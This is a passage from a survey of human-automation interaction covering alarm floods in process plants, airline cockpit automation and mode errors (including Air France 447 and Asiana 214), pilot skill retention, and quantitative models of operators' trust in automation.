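Bainbridge warned that a "proliferation of flashing red lights" would confuse operators. Computer control later made the problem worse, because engineers could add an alarm in software without finding room for it on a panel. In 1994, alarms overwhelmed operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, during the hours of disturbances before an explosion. A 1998 report for Britain's safety regulator, cited in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, found the same alarm problems throughout industry. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) drew heavily on that report for its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. The other main document on alarm systems is ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

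EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 both set limits for each operator's workstation. In normal running, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, and ISA-18.2 gives about two in ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can respond. The usual threshold is more than ten in ten minutes, which leaves less than a minute to read each alarm, work out its cause and act. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. After a major upset, EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with". Above 100, it says, operators are likely to stop using the alarm system.

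A plant can meet its monthly alarm targets and still overwhelm its operators. On 20 September 2022, liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, escaped and caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killing two brothers who worked there. Operators received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. Yet the refinery had met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of that year, according to the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). One per cent of a month is about seven hours, and all seven can fall in one operator's shift. On the day of the fire, the alarm rate exceeded 50 in ten minutes for a total of four hours.

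In the last 75 minutes, one console produced 765 alarms, or about 102 every ten minutes. The most frequent alarm warned of high flow into the drum from which the naphtha later escaped. It sounded 22 times in one minute, and the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily hidden two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha. Refineries allow this practice, called shelving, so that operators can silence repeats of an alarm they already know about.

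The CSB concluded that simple filtering would have made the flood manageable. A deadband, for example, stops an alarm from resetting until the reading has moved well back inside its limit, so a value that hovers around the limit sets off one alarm instead of dozens. Filtering would have helped, since the six most frequent alarms made up 47% of the total, but the 765 alarms came from 203 sources. Even if each had sounded only once, the operators would have received about 27 every ten minutes, still within EEMUA's "hard to cope with" range. To reduce the number further, designers have to suppress alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as low-flow alarms on equipment that is shut down. This requires them to predict which alarms will not matter in an emergency.

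The CSB asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual alarm floods, including a peak rate. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery has since adopted EEMUA's limits for upsets and tracks alarm counts over ten-minute periods. These cases show that monthly averages can mislead, but not how many plants stay within the limits, because investigators examine alarm records most closely after something has gone wrong.

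### Why most alarms can be false

Operators may have good reason to doubt an alarm even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a dangerous state is present in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and an alarm catches 99% of dangerous states but also sounds in 1% of safe intervals. In 100,000 intervals there are 100 dangerous states, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe intervals. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

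99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

Better detection barely changes this, since even an alarm that caught every dangerous state would be right only 9.1% of the time when it sounded. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of safe intervals raises the figure to about 50%. Silence is much more reliable than an alarm, as only one of the 98,902 silent intervals is dangerous.

An alarm that is wrong 91% of the time is still worth checking, because it raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 9%. The operator has to make about 11 checks for every real danger. If a second alarm has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability of danger is about 91% when both sound. But alarms in a plant often share a sensor or a cause, and then the second adds much less information.

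Operators may stop checking alarms. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. The plant's operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. If all the alarms went to one workstation, the number was at or above today's upper limit of roughly 300 a day.

### Compliance and reliance

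In the early 2000s Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means that when the alarm sounds, the operator acts as if there is danger. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower use of the word, means that when the alarm is silent, the operator carries on as if all is well. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, so that operators respond late or not at all. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, so that operators keep checking the instruments themselves and have less attention for other work. At Three Mile Island the operators had too many alarms to comply with, and they relied on a valve light that wrongly indicated all was well.

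Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested the distinction between compliance and reliance in 2007. Thirty-two students kept a cursor on a moving target while monitoring a simulated system with the help of an automatic aid. An aid that tended to miss failures mainly reduced reliance. One that tended to give false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more. One explanation is that operators recognize a false alarm as soon as they check, and lose confidence in the whole system, but can overlook a miss. The students met failures much more often than plant operators do, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a control room.

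A more sensitive alarm misses fewer dangerous conditions but also gives more false alarms. Its benefit depends on how many false alarms operators will tolerate before they stop responding. Some plants also have diagnostic aids that suggest the cause of a fault, and operators may follow a wrong suggestion.

### Recent experiments on workload

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested whether automation reduces operators' workload. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes two simulator experiments in which students followed an emergency procedure for a loss of electrical power. In the first, 45 students worked through 25 steps with a computer aid that gave wrong advice on two of them. In one session the aid acted only if the student approved (level 5 on Sheridan's scale), and in the other it acted unless the student vetoed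 it within a set time (level 6).

The veto version did not reduce workload, although the researchers had expected it to. Students responded faster with it, in 7.3 seconds on average instead of 8.8, but they felt more time pressure, rating it 28 out of 100 instead of 19. Overall scores on the NASA Task Load Index were 25 and 22, too close to count as a difference. Brain activity and heart rate variability also pointed to higher workload with the veto. Watkins and colleagues suggest that the students had to keep track of how long they had left to object.

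In the second experiment, 31 students approved or rejected each of the aid's suggestions while also watching 12 gauges for low readings. They rated their workload at only about 17 out of 100, yet caught just 58% of the low readings. Those who did better on the gauges also tended to do better on the procedure, which suggests that students were not missing readings because they were concentrating on the procedure. The part of the procedure they did worst was also a monitoring task, in which they watched one instrument for five minutes at a time and were right 83% of the time. In an earlier study from the same programme, detection on this kind of task fell within five minutes, much sooner than Bainbridge's half-hour.

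Watkins and colleagues also report that students depended on the aid in 94% of simple checks but only 47% of these monitoring tasks. The two figures are not comparable. For the checks, the formula counts correct rejections of wrong advice as dependence, so it measures accuracy. In the monitoring tasks, students could respond on the panel as soon as they saw a change, but the aid gave its verdict only at the end of the five minutes, so some of the apparent reluctance to use it may be due to students noticing the change first.

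Watkins and colleagues review other control-room studies, which also give mixed results. Automation reduced workload during a long reactor shutdown but not when operators had to reset alarms. In another study, automatic resetting was faster and took less effort, yet experienced operators preferred to do it by hand. Automated procedures reduced workload compared with paper ones, but also reduced situation awareness.

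The NRC programme uses students because trained operators are scarce and can solve the same problem in many different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. It simplified the panels for the students and gave them steps that required no understanding of reactor physics. Lin and colleagues found similar workload ratings in 30 expert operators (27.9) and 71 students (30.9). This supports using students to study the workload of set steps, such as finding a control or reading a gauge. But the experts used conventional panels and the students used touchscreens, so the effects of experience and equipment could have cancelled each other out.

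Lin and colleagues also suggest that automation lowers workload, because students in the first of the two experiments rated their workload lower than either of these groups did. That comparison is weaker still, since those students also used computerised procedures instead of paper ones. Lin and colleagues state that the students worked alone, but Watkins and colleagues state that they worked in a crew with two researchers.

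Experiments with students cannot test Bainbridge's claim about skill loss, because students have no operating skill to lose. A single session also cannot show how trust develops over years of reliable service, or how an experienced crew diagnoses a fault that its procedures do not cover. Studies of licensed crews in full simulators come closer to answering these questions, but researchers dispute whether the results show that more automation makes failures worse.

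## Airline cockpits and the redistribution of workload, from the 1980s

In the early 1980s, airliners such as the Boeing 757 and 767 came with computers that could fly most of a route. Pilots call this design the "glass cockpit" because screens replaced many of the dials. Its main component is the flight management system. Pilots type the planned route, altitudes and speeds into it on a keypad, and it follows the plan from shortly after take-off. For a quick change, such as a new heading from air traffic control, they can dial a value into a separate panel.

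### What designers expected and what pilots reported

In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Wiener and Curry gave safety and saving money as the two main reasons for automating. Human error was the stated cause of more than half of aircraft accidents, and a 3% saving in fuel could have raised one large US airline's profits by 23%. Airlines also wanted to do without the flight engineer, the third crew member on large aircraft, so the new cockpit had to keep the workload within what two pilots could handle. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing designed both a two-person and a three-person cockpit for the 767, in case unions or regulators insisted on a third crew member.

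Earl Wiener then spent three years studying 757 crews at two US airlines. Wiener (1989) reported in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* that the pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload. According to the National Research Council, about a third agreed that automation reduced their workload and about a third disagreed.

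Both groups could be right, because the effect depended on the phase of flight. In cruise, the computer took over steering and calculation when pilots had little else to do. Near an airport, a late change of runway meant reprogramming the computer while the crew were also slowing down, descending and talking to controllers. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener noted that pilots also had less time to look outside near an airport. He called such automation "clumsy", because it helps most when work is light and adds work when pilots are already busy.

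*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) includes an example from a pilot. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the computer, so the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. By the time they worked out why, their airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

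Roscoe (1992) disputed Wiener's findings in *Workload in the Glass Cockpit*, which reported on pilots at Britannia Airways, where he was medical consultant. The researchers recorded heart rate, and workload ratings on a ten-point scale, for twelve pilots who flew the older 737-200 and later the 767. Over 73 flights, workload was almost always lower in the 767. Roscoe also objected that Wiener had asked pilots to agree or disagree with a leading statement: "Automation does not reduce total workload since there is more to monitor now."

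The objection to the wording is fair, but Roscoe's own interviews partly support Wiener. Of 37 pilots, 32 said that the 767 had often been more work than the 737 at first, especially just before and during departure. After about six months it was usually less work, so experience explains some of the disagreement. In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of Wiener's survey for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. Their 562 pilots had far more hours on the aircraft than Wiener's. They were also less divided, and leaned slightly towards the view that automation reduced workload. Yet they agreed more than Wiener's pilots that setting up the automation could take more effort than flying by hand. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that this was because denser air traffic now required more reprogramming, or because the two airlines had different policies.

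Automation also moved work from one pilot to the other. One pilot flies while the second handles the radio, checklists and settings. In Roscoe's data, a departure flown by hand with computer guidance was easier in the 767 than in the 737 for the pilot who was flying, but harder for the second pilot, who had to keep changing the settings. A simulator study, *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, compared crews in the traditional DC-9 and its glass-cockpit successor, the MD-88. The MD-88 crews rated their workload higher and did not do better on any measure, although most differences were small.

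In quiet phases of flight, the problem was instead low arousal. Roscoe found signs of it during the cruise, especially at night. In 1994 Daniel, a designer of the Airbus A310, said of pilots' workload, "Perhaps we have to increase it."

### Mode errors

A mode is a setting that determines how the automation behaves and responds to input. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. A simple device changes modes only when the user tells it to, but a flight management system also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or is about to fly too slowly. Small labels on the main flight display show which modes are active.

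Nadine Sarter and David Woods asked 737-300 pilots at one airline about their difficulties. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said there were modes or features they did not understand. Twenty-eight reports concerned modes that had changed without a command from the pilot. Only 15% of the pilots approached replied, and those with problems to report may have been more willing to reply.

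The researchers next tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Some of their questions concerned the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically. During take-off in the 737-300 it goes through this sequence:

1. Before take-off the autothrottle is armed but does not move the levers.
2. The pilot pushes the levers part of the way forward and presses a take-off button. The label changes to "N1", and the autothrottle moves the levers to take-off thrust.
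3. At 64 knots the label changes to "THR HOLD". The autothrottle now leaves the levers alone, and the pilot can move them by hand.

If the crew must abandon the take-off at 40 knots, the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull the levers back, because it is still in N1 mode and will otherwise push them forward again. At 70 knots, the pilot only has to pull the levers back.

Just before the pilots took off, the researchers asked them how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. One of the four who did was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it. But the pilots only described what they would do. Some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, which would also have worked if they had realised they needed to.

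Later in the flight, the simulated radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed, and its symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, so a missing symbol is evidently a poor warning.

Sarter and Woods link mode errors to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990, which killed 92 people. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Selecting it at that point also switched the automation to "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and holds speed by lowering the nose. The crew discovered this about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the earlier target.

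### What Boeing 747 pilots looked at

Airlines expect pilots to read the mode labels after every change. When Hutchins and colleagues asked pilots whether they always did this, most said yes, but several wrote in the margin that they did not and knew they should. Self-reports are therefore weak evidence of how consistently pilots read the labels.

In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an eye-tracking study of how pilots monitor cockpit automation. Twenty experienced 747-400 pilots, both captains and first officers, flew an hour-long simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A member of the research team acted as the second pilot, and the scenario included several events that were hard to follow without watching the automation. The researchers also tested how well the pilots understood the automation's modes.

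The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had become active, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. At other times they looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. The causes of these errors therefore included poor displays and gaps in knowledge as well as where the pilots looked.

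Senders's sampling model would partly predict this pattern, since speed and altitude change continually and the mode labels change only occasionally. Watching the aircraft's speed and path instead of the labels is also reasonable as long as a wrong mode soon visibly affects them. It fails when the effect is delayed or appears too late to correct.

Gaze data can also make pilots seem less aware than they are. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can know things they have not looked at directly. For instance, a pilot who never glances at the mode label may still know the new mode because a colleague said it aloud.

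### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

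The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. Valid speed readings returned about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

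The flight recorders show the control inputs, the warnings and what the crew said, but not why the pilots ignored the stall warning. The BEA suggested that they might have done so because they had seldom heard it in training, took it for a false alarm, or thought they were flying too fast. The warning system may have added to the confusion. It was designed to fall silent when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, so at one stage the warning came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

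According to the report, neither co-pilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They may therefore never have had these skills, although commentators now use the accident as a standard example of pilots losing their flying skills to automation. The BEA also examined 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on similar aircraft. Apart from some deliberate descents, those crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, so unreliable airspeed did not make a crash inevitable.

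The accident is a severe case of automation shifting workload from one moment to another. The automation flew the aircraft through hours of quiet cruise, then within seconds handed control back to the pilots, who faced contradictory instrument readings and had reduced protection.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying it was experienced but new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent themselves.

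According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the aircraft was too high, and the captain selected a mode he expected to bring it down faster. But the crew had already set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb towards it. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them, much as in the 737 take-off sequence.

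The captain believed the autothrottle would still maintain the speed, but the speed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103. At about 200 feet, the crew noticed that they were low and slow, but they did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

The NTSB named four probable causes: the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed, and the delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors it listed included fatigue and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had explained poorly.

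The recorded speeds and modes are not in doubt, but the reasons for the poor monitoring are partly inferred. The NTSB thought expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation had all probably contributed, but nobody can say how much each did. Asiana emphasised the autothrottle's logic and the lack of an adequate warning, while Boeing maintained that the aircraft had worked as designed and that abandoning the landing in time would have prevented the accident. These positions are compatible, since an autothrottle can work as designed and still behave in a way a trained captain does not expect.

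### Which flying skills survive

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators who only monitor would lose their manual skill. Airlines had already seen signs of this. Wiener and Curry quote a training manager whose co-pilots had become passive after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these co-pilots moved to the older 707 to train as captains, the airline had to double their en route training time.

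Stephen Casner and colleagues tested the prediction in 2014. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even in pilots who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

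In another 747-400 simulator study, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, Casner and Jonathan Schooler asked 18 pilots what they were thinking about. With the higher of two levels of automation, thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27% of reports, while thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%. Pilots therefore used much of the freed attention as designers had hoped. But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7% when they were having difficulty.

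Neither study shows that mind-wandering causes skills to fade, because pilots with weaker skills may be less engaged, and neither followed the same pilots over several years. A larger study, published in 2016 by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, gives a less reassuring picture of manual control. It compared 126 airline pilots who flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. Basic control can thus remain adequate while becoming less precise, and Casner's results suggest that thinking skills are at greater risk.

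### Monitoring procedures and manual practice

Airlines and regulators have responded partly by redefining the second pilot's job. Many now call this person the "pilot monitoring" instead of the "pilot not flying". Procedures usually require pilots to say mode changes aloud, check each other's entries into the computer and speak up when speed or altitude drifts.

Pilots also have their own ways of managing automation. In *Trust but Verify* (2010), Bhana reported on a survey of 273 pilots at a large airline. Some treated the automation "like a bad copilot" and watched it most closely when modes changed. Others switched to simpler modes, or flew by hand when programming became too much work. One wrote, "I use automation but I don't trust it". Another said some colleagues were very good at cross-checking and others did not do it at all.

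Cockpit observations confirm that crews often do not carry out procedures as written. In 2010, Key Dismukes and Ben Berman of NASA reported that observers on 60 airline flights had recorded 899 departures from good practice. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring, including missed or late call-outs. Crews caught fewer than one in five of all the departures. Most had no consequences, so the count does not show how often such lapses matter. There is also little evidence on whether a second pilot's monitoring works, because researchers have mostly studied the pilot who is flying, as *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017) points out.

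Training in the automation has been another weak point. After a 1994 crash at Nagoya in Japan, in which a pilot tried to overpower the autopilot, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a review. Learmount reports that its co-chair said most pilots learned to handle the automation on the job and needed about a year to become competent. Sarter and Woods had reached a similar view after watching pilots in training learn "recipes" for standard tasks but not how the modes fitted together.

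In 2013, the FAA advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow, to preserve their manual skill. It also required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and unreliable airspeed, and gave them until 2019 to comply. In Bhana's survey, 85% of pilots said they already flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue permitted, though a third of those who commented on automation worried about losing their skills. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

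The comparison between long-haul and short-haul pilots supports regular practice, but it didn't test the effect of giving pilots extra practice. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps the map and the computer's guidance practices the skills that Casner found to be in good condition. Practicing the weaker skills would mean working out the aircraft's position and next steps without those aids, preferably in a simulator.

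### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Some manufacturers and airlines want to reduce the crew again. The proposal closest to adoption, extended minimum-crew operations, would leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, so airlines could fly long routes with fewer pilots.

A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot fly while the other rests is as safe as flying with two. The lone pilot might fall ill, fall asleep or have to leave the controls to use the toilet. Nobody would check that pilot's actions, and a colleague woken to help would need time to become fully alert. EASA turned to research on how new cockpit technology could first improve safety with two pilots.

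Roscoe's workload ratings from simulated engine fires at take-off are consistent with this. Overall workload was similar for the second pilot (4 to 5.5 out of ten) and the pilot flying (3.5 to 5.5), but the second pilot's peaks were higher, reaching 6.5 rather than 5.5. Automation had made the flying easier, but someone still had to work through the emergency. In a single-pilot cockpit, automation would have to take over much of that work as well. Air France 447 illustrates the problem of returning from rest. The captain had less than three minutes to understand a situation that had developed without him.

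### Automation's contribution to safety

Flying became much safer over the period in which these accidents happened. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Automation is only one of the reasons, since engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control, training and accident investigation also improved.

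Comparing aircraft types comes closer to isolating automation's effect on safety. By the mid-1990s, glass-cockpit airliners went substantially longer between accidents that destroyed the aircraft than the previous generation had, according to the National Research Council, although the figures left out two recent 757 crashes. But newer aircraft also differ in their engines and often in the airlines that fly them, among other things. Accident reports are also an incomplete measure because they record crashes that automation contributed to, but usually there is no record of those it prevented.

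The ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of flying into the ground, provides some of the clearest evidence because countries began to require it at a known time. In the five years after it was widely installed in 1975, such accidents fell sharply in the countries that required it, even though early versions gave so many false alarms that pilots complained. The system has a low degree of automation, since it only warns the pilots, who still fly the aircraft.

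## Trust in machines becomes measurable, 1987 to 2004

Wiener's surveys recorded what pilots thought of their automation, but not how their trust changed each time it worked or failed. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed a way to study those changes. Sheridan had suggested in the 1970s that trust might guide how people deal with machines, as it guides how they deal with one another. Muir took existing theories of trust between people and worked out what each part would mean for a machine. She and her colleague Neville Moray then tested the resulting theory using a simulated milk plant, and Moray and John Lee extended the work.

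### From trusting people to trusting machines

Muir combined two theories of trust. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as the expectation that the natural and social order will persist, that people are competent in their roles, and that they will put others' interests first when duty requires it. John Rempel and colleagues thought trust in close relationships grew in stages, from predictability (the partner behaves consistently) to dependability (the partner is a reliable person) to faith (the partner will stay reliable in new situations).

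According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir applied the stages of trust between people to machines. Predictability is the consistency of the machine's actions, dependability is how far the operator can count on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will cope with situations for which there is no evidence yet. Muir expected the stages to follow in the same order as they do between people.

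Operators could now rate each part of trust on a scale. The analogy with trust between people is weakest for duty and motives, because a pump has neither. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that became the field's standard reference, notes that a machine has only its designers' intentions and does not know whether anyone trusts it. The review describes an experiment in which people could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person but was really the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both cases when the pump performed worse, but it was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants thought their partner was a machine. When they thought it was a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they themselves appeared.

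### The pasteurisation plant

In Muir and Moray's simulation, raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump and a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 °C counted as pasteurised and went to the output vat. Cooler milk went back to the start, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. The operator had to pasteurise as much milk as possible. In automatic mode the pump matched its rate to the incoming flow, and in manual mode the operator typed in a rate. The researchers could make the pump or its display inaccurate and ask operators how much they trusted the pump.

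*Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), by Muir and Moray, reports two experiments with the plant. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because operators can correct for a constant error. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less, but preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it.

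The stages came in the opposite order to the one Muir predicted. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, then predictability. According to Lee and See, this happened because operators started with a written description of what the pump was for but no experience of how it behaved, so they had to rely mostly on faith.

Later studies, however, did not reproduce this order. For her thesis, Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and tested 12 male students in Japan, more than in the original study. Dependability predicted trust best at most stages, and a later experiment with engineering students gave a similar result. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) also found that faith was not the best predictor. The type of fault mattered less in the thesis than Muir and Moray had found. Neither order is well established, because the groups were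 small and people may not clearly separate the three ratings. Muir and Moray's finding that trust follows perceived competence has held up better.

John Lee and Moray gave their operators more to delegate. Operators could run each of the plant's two pumps and its heater automatically or by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault. These operators evidently noticed the faults, whereas supervisors with other work to do often miss the first failure after a long reliable run.

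### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray first predicted each trust rating from the plant's current performance and whether a fault had occurred. This left out memory, although operators who had just seen a fault still trusted the pump less on the next trial. In 1992 they published an equation that included the previous trial. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* gives it as

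*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

- *T*(*t*) is trust on trial *t*, and *T*(*t* − 1) is trust on the trial before. The constant φ₁ determines how much of the earlier trust carries over.
- *P* is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input. *A*₁ is the weight operators give it, and φ₂ adjusts the weight of the previous trial's performance.
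- *F* represents the occurrence of a fault. Its weight *A*₂ is negative if faults lower trust. The review does not define φ₃, but from its position it does for faults what φ₂ does for performance.
- *a*(*t*) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

Suppose φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero and a fault has a weight of −2. A fault on a single trial lowers trust by 2 points. If performance is unchanged, trust is still 1.2 points down on the next trial, then 0.7, then 0.4. If the fault continues, the effects add up until trust is 5 points lower. In this example, trust can then recover only if performance improves, for instance because the operator learns to work around the fault. Lee and See report that trust began to recover from lasting faults in this way.

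With these values, the equation predicts that trust will recover fully after a brief fault. In the experiment, trust did not fully recover. Lee and See suggest this is because operators can watch an automatic pump only while using it, so those who have switched to manual control get no evidence that it is working again. They also note that the equation doesn't explain why the influences should simply add up, and that it applies only where researchers can measure performance and faults as they did in the plant.

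Faults were rare in these experiments but common in one by Yang and colleagues, who gave 75 people a picture-memory test and an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, saw the aid's suggestion, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid. Failures again changed trust more than successes did. Participants also judged the aid partly by how its advice affected their results. Their trust fell further when a wrong suggestion was followed by a wrong final answer than when they still answered correctly, and a correct suggestion raised trust more if their first choice had been wrong.

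A model by Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang, which predicted trust better than the 1992 equation, shows how this imbalance can affect trust over time. It calculates trust as α/(α + β), where each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. If failures count three times as much as successes, trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. That is too low, and more experience does not correct it. Each new trial also changes trust less than the one before, so someone who had used the aid for a long time would be slow to notice that it had got worse.

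### Trust minus self-confidence

Reliance also depends on self-confidence, so Lee and Moray asked operators to rate their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. In John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), the thesis behind this work, operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not.

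A model based on these ratings accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers, and another experiment with different faults gave similar results. These figures are high for a study of behaviour, but they don't reflect trust alone, because the model also included each operator's general bias towards automatic or manual control. It was also a time-series model, so some of its success may come from people tending to carry on with whatever they were doing.

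In 2006 Ji Gao and John Lee turned the comparison into a model of how the choice develops. Trust and self-confidence each move a fixed fraction of the way towards the operator's latest estimate of what the machine, or the operator, can do. The preference for automation is the difference:

preference = trust − self-confidence

An operator might start with a trust of 80 in the automation and a self-confidence of 60. The automation then deteriorates and deserves a trust of only 40, and the operator's trust moves a fifth of the way toward that level each round. Trust falls to 72, 66, 60.5 and then 56, so the operator keeps using the automation for three more rounds, then switches to manual once trust is below self-confidence. After a repair, the same operator may stay in manual control indefinitely because they see no new evidence of how the automation performs. Small differences in initial trust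 can therefore leave two people with opposite habits. One starts with automatic control, sees it work and trusts it more, while the other stays in manual control and never sees it work.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe a navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way. Their reaction was sensible if they knew the roads. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed equally well.

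### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley gave the field terms for the ways reliance can go wrong. *Use* is voluntarily choosing to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how people will perform afterwards, leaving the operator with whatever tasks haven't been automated.

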